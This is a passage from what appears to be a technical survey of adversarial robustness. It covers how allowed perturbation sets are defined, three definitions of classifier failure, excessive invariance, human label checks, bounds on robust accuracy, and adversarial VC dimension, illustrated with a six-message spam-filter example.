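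Frias's explanation is that reversing an instruction may change only one word, whereas a full paraphrase replaces most of the words. The audit was small, with one annotator, but *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example from a different embedding model. Two nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The best two models in the audit separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both kept the same share of the original's words. But across nine model configurations and five thresholds taken from existing software and vendors' advice, balanced accuracy never exceeded 70 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

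### Constraints on programs and other real objects

A malware detector usually works on a list of features, such as a 1 for each permission that an app requests and a 0 for each that it does not. It is easy to define a distance between two such lists, but an attacker has to deliver a working app. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define the permitted changes on the objects themselves. In their formalisation, (x, z) is in R when a sequence of changes turns x into z and satisfies four constraints:

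- *Available transformations.* The attacker can carry out every change in the sequence automatically. They may, for example, be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- *Preserved semantics.* x and z give the same results on a chosen set of tests. Pierazzi and colleagues rely on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.
- *Plausibility.* A person who inspects z believes that it is a genuine object of its kind. Source code, for instance, should look as if someone wrote it by hand. This usually requires human judgement.
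- *Robustness to preprocessing.* Expected clean-up steps leave z unchanged. If the defender's software strips out code that never runs, an attack that depends on such code fails.

The relation is reflexive if the original object passes the last two checks. It is not symmetric when the attacker can only add code. In the row of six, suppose an edit can only change a message into the next higher-numbered one. Then N(4) = {4, 5}, and the threshold classifier becomes locally robust at message 4, though still not at message 3. If the attacker can make any number of changes, the relation is transitive, because two permitted sequences of changes combine into a longer permitted sequence, and if each leaves the test results identical, so does the combination. A cap on the number of changes would make the relation non-transitive.

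When R is specified by preserved semantics, the two programs in each pair give the same test results, so no chain of pairs can connect programs with different results. If the tests reliably distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones, a detector can therefore be globally robust without giving every program the same label. However, a finite set of tests may miss a difference in behaviour.

The formalisation also explains why a change to a feature list may match no real object. The mapping from objects to features usually has no inverse, so several objects may share one list and some lists may belong to no object. Suppose a detector records whether an app calls a certain function and whether it imports the library that contains it. An app that does neither has the features (0, 0). An attack on the features alone might aim for (1, 0), but no working app can call the function without importing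 the library. The attacker has to settle for (1, 1):

(0, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

The first list on the left describes the original app, the second describes the intended change, and the third describes what Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*. These are changes the attacker did not want but had to make to keep the object valid. These side effects may make detection more or less likely, and the attacker generally cannot calculate their effect in advance.

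Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on a real object requires a successful attack on its feature list, as long as the constraints on the lists allow every change an attacker can make to a real object. A detector that withstands every permitted change to its features is therefore safe against the corresponding real objects. A successful attack on the features doesn't guarantee one on a real object, because the list that fools the detector may not match any real object. This difference rarely arises for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately.

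### Sets learned from examples

Some changes are easy to photograph and hard to write down, such as fog or evening light. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the allowed set from pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. They train a generator g that takes the original x and a short list of numbers u, called a code, and produces an altered image. The learned set is

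N(x) = {g(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε},

where ‖u‖ is the length of the code. One code might add fog and another might blur the picture. This turns an allowed set that nobody could describe into an ordinary ball of codes, to which existing methods for small perturbations apply.

The generator is part of a *conditional variational autoencoder*, which has two other networks. During training, an encoder takes both images in a pair and outputs a range of codes for the change. A prior network outputs a range from the original image alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the altered image and penalises differences between the two ranges, so that the trained model can define the set from the original image alone.

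Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained model of this kind has two properties. The *necessary subset* property, which matters for testing against an adversary, holds for a pair when some member of N(x) lies within a small error of the real altered image. The *sufficient likelihood* property, which matters for generating realistic training data, holds when codes drawn at random from the ball give the altered image a high enough likelihood.

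The proof of the first property assumes that codes from the encoder reconstruct the altered image with an average squared error of e, and that a ball of radius r around the encoder's central code contains a share 1 − α of them. At least one code in the ball must then have an error of at most e/(1 − α), because otherwise the codes in the ball would alone raise the average above e. With e = 0.09 and 1 − α = 0.9, that error is at most 0.1. The penalty for disagreement keeps this code near the centre of the prior network's range too, so a slightly larger ball around that centre must contain it. The second proof bounds the average error over random codes, but its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the disagreement between the networks.

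They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur and fog. The closest image they could find in the learned set had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for random members. On photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, the figures were 0.006 and 0.049.

A set can have both properties and still be too wide. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the average error is below 0.01, but an adversary can choose the code at its peak. They also set ε large enough to cover every pair in a held-out sample, because they consider a set that is too large generally better for testing attacks than one that is too small. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing attacks, but the classifier may then fail on an image that no real fog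 or lamp would produce.

Deciding whether (x, z) is in R requires searching for a code that reproduces z and choosing a tolerance, since the match is almost never exact. None of the three properties is guaranteed. For example, a model trained to add fog to clear pictures is not trained to remove it, and may not be able to reproduce the clear picture exactly. The set also reflects only the changes in its training pairs. In these experiments no adversary made those changes, so only tests against real attacks can show whether the set covers what attackers do.

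### Named features

Another approach starts from a written requirement and names the features that should not affect it. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, give the example of a self-driving car that must not accelerate when a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The other vehicle's colour, its type and the background should make no difference. In their framework, SeFaR, an expert arranges such features in trees. "Vehicle in front" branches into colour and type, and type branches into truck, bus and sedan. An image-editing model then receives a photograph and an instruction to change only one feature.

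The resulting relation pairs x with z when z differs from x in one named feature and the condition in the requirement still holds. SeFaR checks whether the system still meets the requirement on z. This is slightly different from requiring the same prediction, because the prediction can change without violating the requirement. For example, a car that brakes a little harder behind a green truck still meets a requirement not to accelerate.

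If the editor worked perfectly, the relation would be reflexive and symmetric. It would not be transitive, since changing a blue sedan into a green sedan and then into a green truck alters two features. If the tester allowed any combination of the named features to change, the relation would be an equivalence relation, and each class would contain all the scenes that agree on everything else. A real editor's output varies from run to run, so changing a car from blue to green and back may not restore the original picture.

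Mozumder and colleagues applied SeFaR to a simulated car, a NASA test rover and images from Mars. For each requirement, they took 100 images and edited each one ten times per feature. Automatic checks found that 93.4 per cent of the edited images still satisfied the requirement's condition. The figure was lowest for changes to tree density, at 71.4 per cent, but the researchers inspected examples and concluded that the checks were too strict. In the test where the car follows another vehicle, turning that vehicle green caused failures in 39.7 per cent of images, compared with 11.3 per cent for blue. Since the checks rejected only 8.7 per cent of the edited driving images overall, faulty edits are unlikely to explain most of the failures with green vehicles.

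SeFaR can find some features that the expert forgot. A second model describes the differences between the original and edited images, which is how the researchers discovered that teal vehicles also caused failures. But it can only describe changes that the editor happened to make. The expert also has to judge correctly which features are irrelevant. Changing a bus to a sedan is harmless under the rule about acceleration, but not under a rule against passing a stopped school bus, which no longer applies once the bus is gone.

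## When related inputs have different true labels

A relation may pair inputs that have different true labels, as when an edit replaces a stopped school bus with a sedan. To judge whether a classifier h fails on such a pair (x, z), someone must first decide the correct label for z.

### Three definitions of failure

As before, c(x) is the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of failure in the literature, which differ in what they compare with the prediction h(z). The adversary succeeds at x if some z in N(x) meets the condition:

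- *Prediction change:* h(z) ≠ h(x). The classifier should not change its answer.
- *Corrupted instance:* h(z) ≠ c(x). The classifier should give the true label of the original, whatever has happened to it since.
- *Error region:* h(z) ≠ c(z). The classifier should be right about the input in front of it.

A classifier is locally robust at x if no prediction change is possible there. Robust accuracy counts corrupted-instance failures. For the row of six messages with one edit allowed, the table gives the share of messages on which the adversary cannot succeed.

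| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold between 3 and 4 | 6/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Always "legitimate" | 3/6 | 6/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| Threshold between 4 and 5 | 5/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 3/6 |

The usual threshold classifier is right on every message, so the adversary has no error to reach and the classifier scores 6/6 under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions it fails on messages 3 and 4, as before. The constant classifier never changes its answer, but it is wrong on messages 4, 5 and 6. An adversary starting from message 3 can reach message 4, so only messages 1 and 2 are safe under the error-region definition.

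The last row shows a weakness of the corrupted-instance definition. Moving the threshold makes the filter misclassify message 4, but its score under this definition stays at 4/6. Message 3 now counts as robustly classified, because the filter labels every message in N(3) "legitimate", and message 5 no longer does. Only the error-region score differs between the perfect filter and the faulty one.

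If h is right on x, then h(x) = c(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If R preserves labels, meaning that related inputs always have the same true label, then c(x) = c(z), so corrupted instance and error region are the same test. When both conditions hold, all three definitions agree. For example, if R no longer pairs messages 3 and 4, it preserves labels, and the usual threshold classifier scores 6/6 under every definition. The constant classifier is wrong about half the messages, so it scores 3/6 under corrupted instance and error region, but it still scores 6/6 under prediction change.

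Diochnos and colleagues also mention a hybrid, which counts z as a failure only if h(z) differs from both c(x) and c(z). With two classes, this can happen only when x and z have the same true label, so the hybrid ignores pairs whose labels differ. The constant classifier scores 3/6 under the hybrid because message 3 no longer counts as a failure.

### How far apart the definitions can be

Diochnos and colleagues tested whether the choice matters for a classifier learned by a standard algorithm. They used strings of 100 bits, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A string's true label is "yes" if every bit on a secret list is 1, a rule called a *monotone conjunction*. The algorithm has to work out the list from labelled strings, and the classifier it learns is also a monotone conjunction, with its own list. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an adversary must flip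 to succeed.

The learner FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. If the secret list has 20 bits, only about one string in a million is a "yes", so a training sample of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, and the learner removes nothing. The resulting classifier labels nearly every string "no" and is almost always right.

An adversary has to set all 100 bits to 1 to change the classifier's prediction, which takes about 50 flips from a typical string. Making the classifier wrong takes only about 10 flips, because the adversary needs to set only the 20 bits on the secret list. The true label is then "yes", but the classifier still answers "no". The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions therefore make this classifier look about five times as robust as the error-region definition does.

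Error-region robustness can also be larger than the number of flips needed to change the prediction. When the secret list had eight bits or fewer, FIND-S recovered it exactly, so no string could make the classifier wrong and its error-region robustness was infinite. For a list of eight, however, about four flips were enough to change the prediction. A second learner, which keeps its own list short, had nearly the same robustness under all three definitions once the secret list reached 20 bits. How much the definitions differ therefore depends on which bits the learned classifier ignores.

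### Excessive invariance

The 100-bit classifier ignores changes that alter the true answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call this *excessive invariance* and argue that the usual approach to robustness encourages it. If N(x) contains an input z with a different true label, a corrupted-instance test requires the classifier to give z the label of x, which is wrong for z. The wider the relation, the more such inputs N(x) contains.

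They first show that tests for excessive sensitivity and tests for excessive invariance find different faults. They return to the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with a classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre using all but ten of the coordinates. It classifies nearly 100 per cent of random points correctly. Starting from a point on the inner sphere, an adversary can enlarge the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, which changes the true label but not the classifier's output. Starting from a point on the outer sphere, the adversary can shrink the other coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones, which changes the output while the point stays on the outer sphere. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a tester who tried only one would miss the fault that the other reveals.

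They then attacked classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. For each of 100 test images, the procedure was:

1. Take the training images of other digits, and rotate, shift, shear and resize each one slightly.
2. Find the result closest to the test image.
3. Alter the test image towards it. In one version the attack changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of 784 on average. In the other it could change every pixel, by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.
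4. Ask people which digit they see.

Forty people took part, and half the images each person saw were unaltered. The most common answer was a new digit for 55 of the 100 images with few changed pixels and for 21 of those with small changes everywhere. Requiring at least 70 per cent of people to agree on the new digit lowers the counts to 48 and 14. Nearly all the classifiers kept the old label on all 21 of the images with small changes everywhere.

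This shows that the usual allowed sets for MNIST contain images with other true labels. It is weaker evidence that robust training causes excessive invariance, because the undefended network did no better on those 21 images. On the other set, the undefended network agreed with people 54 per cent of the time, less often than two robust models did.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make a stronger case in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their undefended network's labels matched people's on 80 per cent of the relabelled images with few changed pixels, compared with 27 to 58 per cent for five robust models, and it also did better than all five on the other sets. When they trained a series of networks against increasingly large pixel changes, the networks trained against larger changes matched people's labels on the relabelled images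 less often. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

One of the networks they targeted is proven to give the correct test label on at least 87 per cent of test images when an adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.4. On 100 images altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96 times but matched people's answers only 63 per cent of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 random test images by hand within the same limit, and the network matched people on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but it concerns accuracy under the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the same network's accuracy can be no more than about 12 per cent, allowing for the small sample, because the 50 images were chosen at random.

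### Why a better radius does not solve the problem

Choosing a smaller limit ε is not enough to avoid this problem, as Tramèr and colleagues explain. Call a distance *aligned* with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. If a distance is not aligned, some input x is closer to an input x₂ of another class than to an input x₁ of its own. With a limit large enough to include x₂, the classifier scores better by ignoring a change that alters the true label. A limit small enough to exclude x₂ also excludes x₁, so the classifier may still be fooled by a change that leaves the true label the same. In the row of six messages, for example, message 3 is legitimate, but it is one edit from message 4, which is spam, and two edits from message 1, which is legitimate.

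Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a picture with a pineapple. They then added to the original picture random noise with the same L2 norm as that change, and the noise was imperceptible.

A tester also cannot expect to find an aligned distance, because building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. It would always be right, because the nearest example would always be from the input's own class. A relation that preserves labels is much easier to find, since it may leave out many pairs with the same label. For example, it could pair only messages that are identical except for capitalisation.

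A network can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test data. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with the label in a data set with little variation. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4 per pixel, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made such features less useful and brought the networks' answers closer to people's. Networks trained against large pixel changes still matched people's answers less well than an undefended network did.

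Ordinary training can also produce excessive invariance. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs heavily while keeping an ordinary network's label unchanged. The network remained fully confident, but a second network could recognise only about 49 per cent of the most altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the number of independent ways in which images can vary while a network confidently puts them in one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class.

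Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such dimensions. This result concerns different inputs from those of Tramèr and colleagues, so the two need not conflict. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, and many of the images they reached show nothing a person would recognise. Tramèr and colleagues counted only images that people could still read as some digit. Robust training may make a network less likely both to classify noise as a cat and to change its label when a 3 is altered into a 5.

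### Checking labels with people

MNIST limits of 0.3 or 0.4 are large. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by about 3 per cent of its range. Many papers assume that such a change can't alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it misclassified 2,629 altered images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled all of these images.

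The labellers were correct about 64 per cent of the time on average. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, about 280 images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent. If people were right about every image the network got right, their score on the full test would be 90.46 per cent.

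These figures come from three colleagues, who also misread some of the unaltered originals, so the attack did not spoil all 727 images. Nobody checked the 7,371 altered images on which the network kept the original label, and any excessive invariance would be among them. The network's answer on those images counts as a success even if the picture now shows something else, so the corrected score removes some unfair failures but still includes any undeserved successes.

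There is little later evidence on this limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience identified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the attacked model had. Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they support Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust models sometimes change what people see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a much larger survey, of 330 people, but participants were asked only whether each image had been altered. An image can be visibly altered and keep its label, so the survey doesn't test whether the labels changed.

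The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it preserves the true label, because some large changes preserve labels well. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) reports that when 60 people labelled images that a generative model had altered well beyond the usual distances, the majority answer was still correct for 94 per cent of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns, and their accuracy stayed above 93 per cent at every level of difficulty.

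Altered text also has to be checked for changes in its true label. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a review. A sentiment classifier that then switches from negative to positive is right, but a corrupted-instance test counts the switch as a failure. *TCAB* estimates how often the original label still applies, using ratings from five people for each of 5,581 altered texts.

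Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) dropped the distance limit in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and generated 1,008 images on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two proposed classes. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the images made to target it, whereas the majority choice among the other viewers matched a person's choice about 86 per cent of the time.

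The average of 50 per cent follows from the design, because each choice matches exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers. But none of the four classifiers stood out as closer to people than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 further robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time, and those with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to people. A robustness score for small changes to photographs is thus a poor guide to where a classifier draws its boundaries on other inputs.

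### Choosing a definition

Prediction change is a suitable measure when the tester has only unlabelled inputs and already knows that R preserves labels, as when R relates inputs that differ only in capitalisation. The tester still has to measure accuracy separately.

The corrupted-instance definition suits tasks where the right answer is a fact about the original input that the adversary cannot change. If someone repaints a 30 sign to read 80, the speed limit is still 30. Similarly, a spammer who turns message 4 into message 3 still delivers the advertisement, so the right label is still that of message 4.

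The error-region definition suits tasks in which the input determines the correct label. If a user rewrites an abusive comment until it is no longer abusive, a moderation filter should publish it. One advantage of this definition is that a perfect classifier always gets a perfect score. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default and use it for their general limits on robustness over bit strings.

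When related inputs can have different true labels, measuring robust accuracy requires the true label of every altered input, including ones that nobody has seen, and some have no clear label. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) measure this uncertainty as 1, minus the share of people who choose the assigned label, plus the share who choose the most popular alternative. An image labelled "cat" that 60 per cent of people call a cat and 30 per cent a dog scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The score is 0 when everyone accepts the label and 2 when everyone chooses the same other label. The images that the best CIFAR-10 models got wrong had much higher scores than randomly chosen ones, so some of the models' errors are on images that people also disagree about.

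Diochnos and colleagues accept that testers without access to the true labels may use one of the other definitions as an estimate. When the input determines the true label, the corrupted-instance score can count correct answers as errors and errors as correct answers. People can check for both mistakes by reviewing a sample of altered inputs to see whether the classifier was right to change its answer or keep it.

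## Robust accuracy over a data distribution

A classifier h may withstand every permitted change to one message and fail on the next. Averaging over the data distribution D turns these separate results into one score. *Robust accuracy* is the probability that h predicts the original's true label on every member of the allowed set:

A_R(h) = P[h(z) = y for every z in N(x)], where (x, y) comes from D.

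The *robust risk* is one minus this probability. With one edit allowed, the threshold classifier in the row of six messages has a robust accuracy of 4/6, or about 67 per cent, which is the corrupted-instance score found earlier.

### Accuracy and stability

The *stability rate* is the probability that h is locally robust at x, whether or not its prediction is correct:

S_R(h) = P[h(z) = h(x) for every z in N(x)].

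Suppose R is reflexive, so that x belongs to N(x). If h gives every member of N(x) the label y, then it gives x the label y, and all the other members get the same prediction as x. Conversely, if h is right about x and never changes its answer on N(x), then it predicts y throughout. So

A_R(h) = P[h(x) = y and h is locally robust at x].

*Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Qi and Wilder, 2019) uses the same idea to extend the corrupted classifier to any number of classes. The extended classifier outputs h(x) where h is locally robust and "always wrong" everywhere else.

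Write A(h) for ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed either A(h) or S_R(h), because success requires both correctness and stability. It also has a lower limit. A failure at x means that h is wrong there or unstable there, and the probability of at least one of these is at most (1 − A(h)) + (1 − S_R(h)). Hence

A(h) + S_R(h) − 1 ≤ A_R(h) ≤ the smaller of A(h) and S_R(h).

For example, if the threshold moves so that the filter labels only message 1 legitimate, the filter is wrong about messages 2 and 3 and unstable at messages 1 and 2. Its accuracy and its stability rate are then both 4/6, so the limits on its robust accuracy are 2/6 and 4/6. Its actual robust accuracy is 3/6, because only message 2 has both faults.

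The limits are useful when labels are scarce, because a tester can measure accuracy on a small labelled sample and stability on a large unlabelled one. If true accuracy is 98 per cent and true stability is 90 per cent, robust accuracy lies between 88 and 90 per cent. The gap between the limits is never wider than the ordinary error rate.

None of this holds in general if R is not reflexive. Suppose a filter labels messages 1 to 4 legitimate, and a mail gateway always turns message 4 into message 5 and leaves the others unchanged. The filter's ordinary accuracy is 5/6, but its robust accuracy is 6/6, because message 4, the only one it would misclassify, never reaches the filter.

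### How the score changes with the relation

Adding pairs to R never raises robust accuracy, as explained earlier, but how far the score falls depends on the added pairs.

Often a tester has scores for two kinds of change, such as misspellings and synonyms, and wants to know what happens if the adversary may choose either. The relation is then the union of R₁ and R₂, and h succeeds at x only if it succeeds against both. If A₁ and A₂ are the separate scores, the same reasoning as before gives

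A₁ + A₂ − 1 ≤ robust accuracy against the union ≤ the smaller of A₁ and A₂.

Robust accuracy against a union of relations can equal either limit. Let R₁ allow a message to stay the same or move up by one, and let R₂ allow it to stay the same or move down by one. The threshold classifier fails only at message 3 against R₁ and only at message 4 against R₂, so it scores 5/6 against each. Against the union it scores 4/6, which is the lower limit. If both relations caused failures on the same messages, the score against the union would be the same as against each relation alone. The lower limit soon becomes weak as more relations are added. A filter that scores 90 per cent against each of five kinds of change could score as little as 50 per cent against an adversary who can choose among them.

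An adversary who combines changes can lower robust accuracy further. A union allows one change of either kind, while a chain allows one change and then another applied to the result. Under a chain of two single edits, the threshold classifier fails on messages 2 to 5 and scores 2/6. With a third edit, messages 1 and 6 can also cross the threshold, so the score falls to 0.

Robust accuracy against each of two changes separately sets no lower limit on robust accuracy against a chain of one followed by the other. Suppose D produced only messages 1 and 6. The threshold classifier would score 100 per cent against one edit and against two edits, but 0 per cent against one edit followed by two. Robust accuracy covers only changes to inputs that D produces, and the second change in a chain applies to an altered input that D may never produce.

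### Scoring abstentions

If a classifier can abstain, the definition of robust accuracy must specify whether abstaining on an altered input counts as a failure. Tramèr does not count it as one, provided the classifier labels the unaltered input correctly. A classifier that abstains on every input therefore has a robust accuracy of 0.

The earlier filter abstains on message 4 and otherwise agrees with the threshold classifier. Under Tramèr's rule, it fails only at message 4 and scores 5/6. If every abstention is an error, it also fails at messages 3 and 5, because the adversary can turn either into message 4, and it scores 3/6. The threshold classifier scores 4/6 under both rules, so abstaining raises robust accuracy under Tramèr's rule and lowers it when every abstention is an error.

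*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) objects that the lenient rule lets a classifier reject an input without penalty after even an infinitesimal change. It proposes that the penalty for rejecting an altered input should never rise as the change gets larger. In the simplest version, rejecting after a small change counts as a full error, and rejecting after a larger one carries no penalty. The table applies the three rules to two filters, with the cut-off for a small change set at one edit.

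| Rule for abstaining on an altered message | One edit allowed, filter abstains on 4 | Two edits allowed, filter abstains on 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Acceptable only after two edits | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| Always an error | 3/6 | 0 |

The compromise seems reasonable for mail. Honest senders also make typing mistakes and will be annoyed by a filter that rejects a message over one, but few honest messages look like heavily disguised spam.

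Robust accuracy scores under different rules, such as whether a classifier may abstain, are not comparable without a correction. Tramèr gives the example of two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10 photographs, both with 90 per cent robust accuracy. The first always answers and is tested against pixel changes of up to 4/255, while the second may abstain and is tested against changes of up to 8/255. His half-radius theorem implies that these claims are equally strong if computing time is ignored. The best published figure for a classifier without abstention at 4/255 was then about 79 per cent, so both claims would have deserved equal suspicion.

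### Estimating the score from a sample

Each test input either passes or fails, so robust accuracy is the average of a quantity that is 0 or 1. Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D, decides each one exactly and reports the share that pass. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such an average strays from its true value, gives

P[the share differs from A_R(h) by t or more] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

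Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95 per cent confidence:

t = √(ln 40 / 2n).

For n = 1,000, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. If 660 of 1,000 messages pass, the true robust accuracy lies between 61.7 and 70.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 inputs, the size of the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, the margin is about 1.4 points.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the allowed sets, so a film review with 10³¹ permitted versions still counts as a single pass or fail. Deciding which is hard because attacks can miss errors and certificates can fail to prove safety, and the margin doesn't account for either problem. The margin is also valid only if the inputs are drawn independently from D, so ten edited copies of one email can't be counted as ten draws.

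The margin applies to one classifier fixed before anyone looks at the test data. If a tester scores 20 classifiers on the same 1,000 inputs and reports the best, that one may have scored highest partly by chance. For all 20 estimates to be within the margin at once, ln 40 must be replaced with ln 800, which widens the margin to 5.8 points. For a million classifiers it is 9.4 points. Training in effect chooses among infinitely many classifiers, and for those this calculation gives no finite margin.

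### Classifiers chosen on the same data

Learning theory handles infinite classes of classifiers by counting the different ways their members can label a sample. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if every possible labelling of the set is produced by some classifier in the class. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, take the class of spam filters that label every message up to some point legitimate and the rest spam. These filters can give any single message either label, but none of them labels an earlier message spam and a later one legitimate, so the class has VC dimension 1.

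Cullina and colleagues adapt the VC dimension to an adversary by counting patterns of errors instead of patterns of labels. Given n labelled inputs, each classifier in the class has a set of those inputs on which the adversary can make it err. The *adversarial VC dimension* is the largest n for which some choice of n labelled inputs produces all 2ⁿ possible sets as the classifier varies. Without an adversary, it equals the ordinary VC dimension.

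Write v for the adversarial VC dimension. Cullina and colleagues prove that there is a constant C for which

C × (v log(v/t) + log(1/δ)) / t²

training examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier in the class with the lowest robust risk on those examples then has a true robust risk within t of the lowest in the class. The bound shows how the requirement grows, but it can't tell a developer how much mail to collect, because the theorem leaves C unspecified.

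They worked out v for *halfspace* classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. With d features, the ordinary VC dimension is d + 1. The adversarial VC dimension is also d + 1 if the adversary can move the input x anywhere within a norm ball of radius r, such as an L2 or L∞ ball. For example, a filter that uses 1,000 word counts has a dimension of 1,001 with or without the adversary. The two dimensions are equal because a halfspace classifier stays correct under every move of size up to r exactly when x is on the correct side of the boundary and more than r away from it. Without an adversary, the distance only has to be above 0, and raising the requirement from 0 to r does not let the class produce all the records for a larger set of inputs. If the adversary can also set k of the features to any value, the dimension falls to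 d + 1 − k, since any halfspace that gives weight to any of those features always fails.

Other classes can behave very differently. Cullina and colleagues construct one with a VC dimension of 1 and an adversarial VC dimension as large as one likes. In two dimensions, take all points with whole-number coordinates and a class of filters that each block a single point. No filter blocks two points, so the VC dimension is 1. Let the adversary change each coordinate by at most 1, and consider two legitimate messages at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The adversary can reach a filter's blocked point as follows:

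| Blocked point | From (−1, 1) | From (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | no |
| (1, 0) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | no | no |

All four records occur, so the adversarial dimension is at least 2, and the same pattern in d dimensions gives at least d.

The adversarial VC dimension can also be smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. The 64 possible filters for the six messages have a VC dimension of 6. If the adversary may make unlimited edits, every filter that uses both labels always fails, so the filters behave in only three distinct ways and their adversarial VC dimension is 1. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that when any input may replace any other, even a class of infinite VC dimension is trivial to learn.

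Qi and Wilder argue that the usual upper bound on the VC dimension of a neural network still holds when an adversary can alter the input. For a network with E connections and units with binary outputs, this bound is of order E log E. They reason that the adversary directly affects only the first layer, where every unit is a halfspace. But they treat each unit as if it faced its own adversary, whereas a single altered input has to act on all the units together. Which units an adversary can flip separately does not determine which combinations of outputs it can produce, so the proof seems incomplete.

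### How much data robustness requires

The bound of Cullina and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust learnability depends on whether the learner must be *proper*, meaning that it must output a member of the class.

A small version of their argument uses three legitimate messages, a, b and c, whose allowed sets do not overlap, and three filters. Each filter blocks one altered version of a different message and nothing else. If D produces only a and b, the filter that blocks a version of c has perfect robust accuracy. A proper learner that has seen only a can rule out the filter that blocks a version of a, but it has to guess between the other two. Montasser and colleagues extend this argument to larger samples. For every sample size, they construct a class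 with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which any proper learner has, with probability at least 1/7, a robust risk above 1/8, although some member of the class has a robust risk of 0.

However, a majority vote of the three filters makes no mistakes, because each altered version is blocked by only one of them. The vote is not a member of the class, so a learner that outputs it is called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner of this general kind succeeds for every relation and every class of finite VC dimension, though their bound on the data it needs could be exponential in that dimension.

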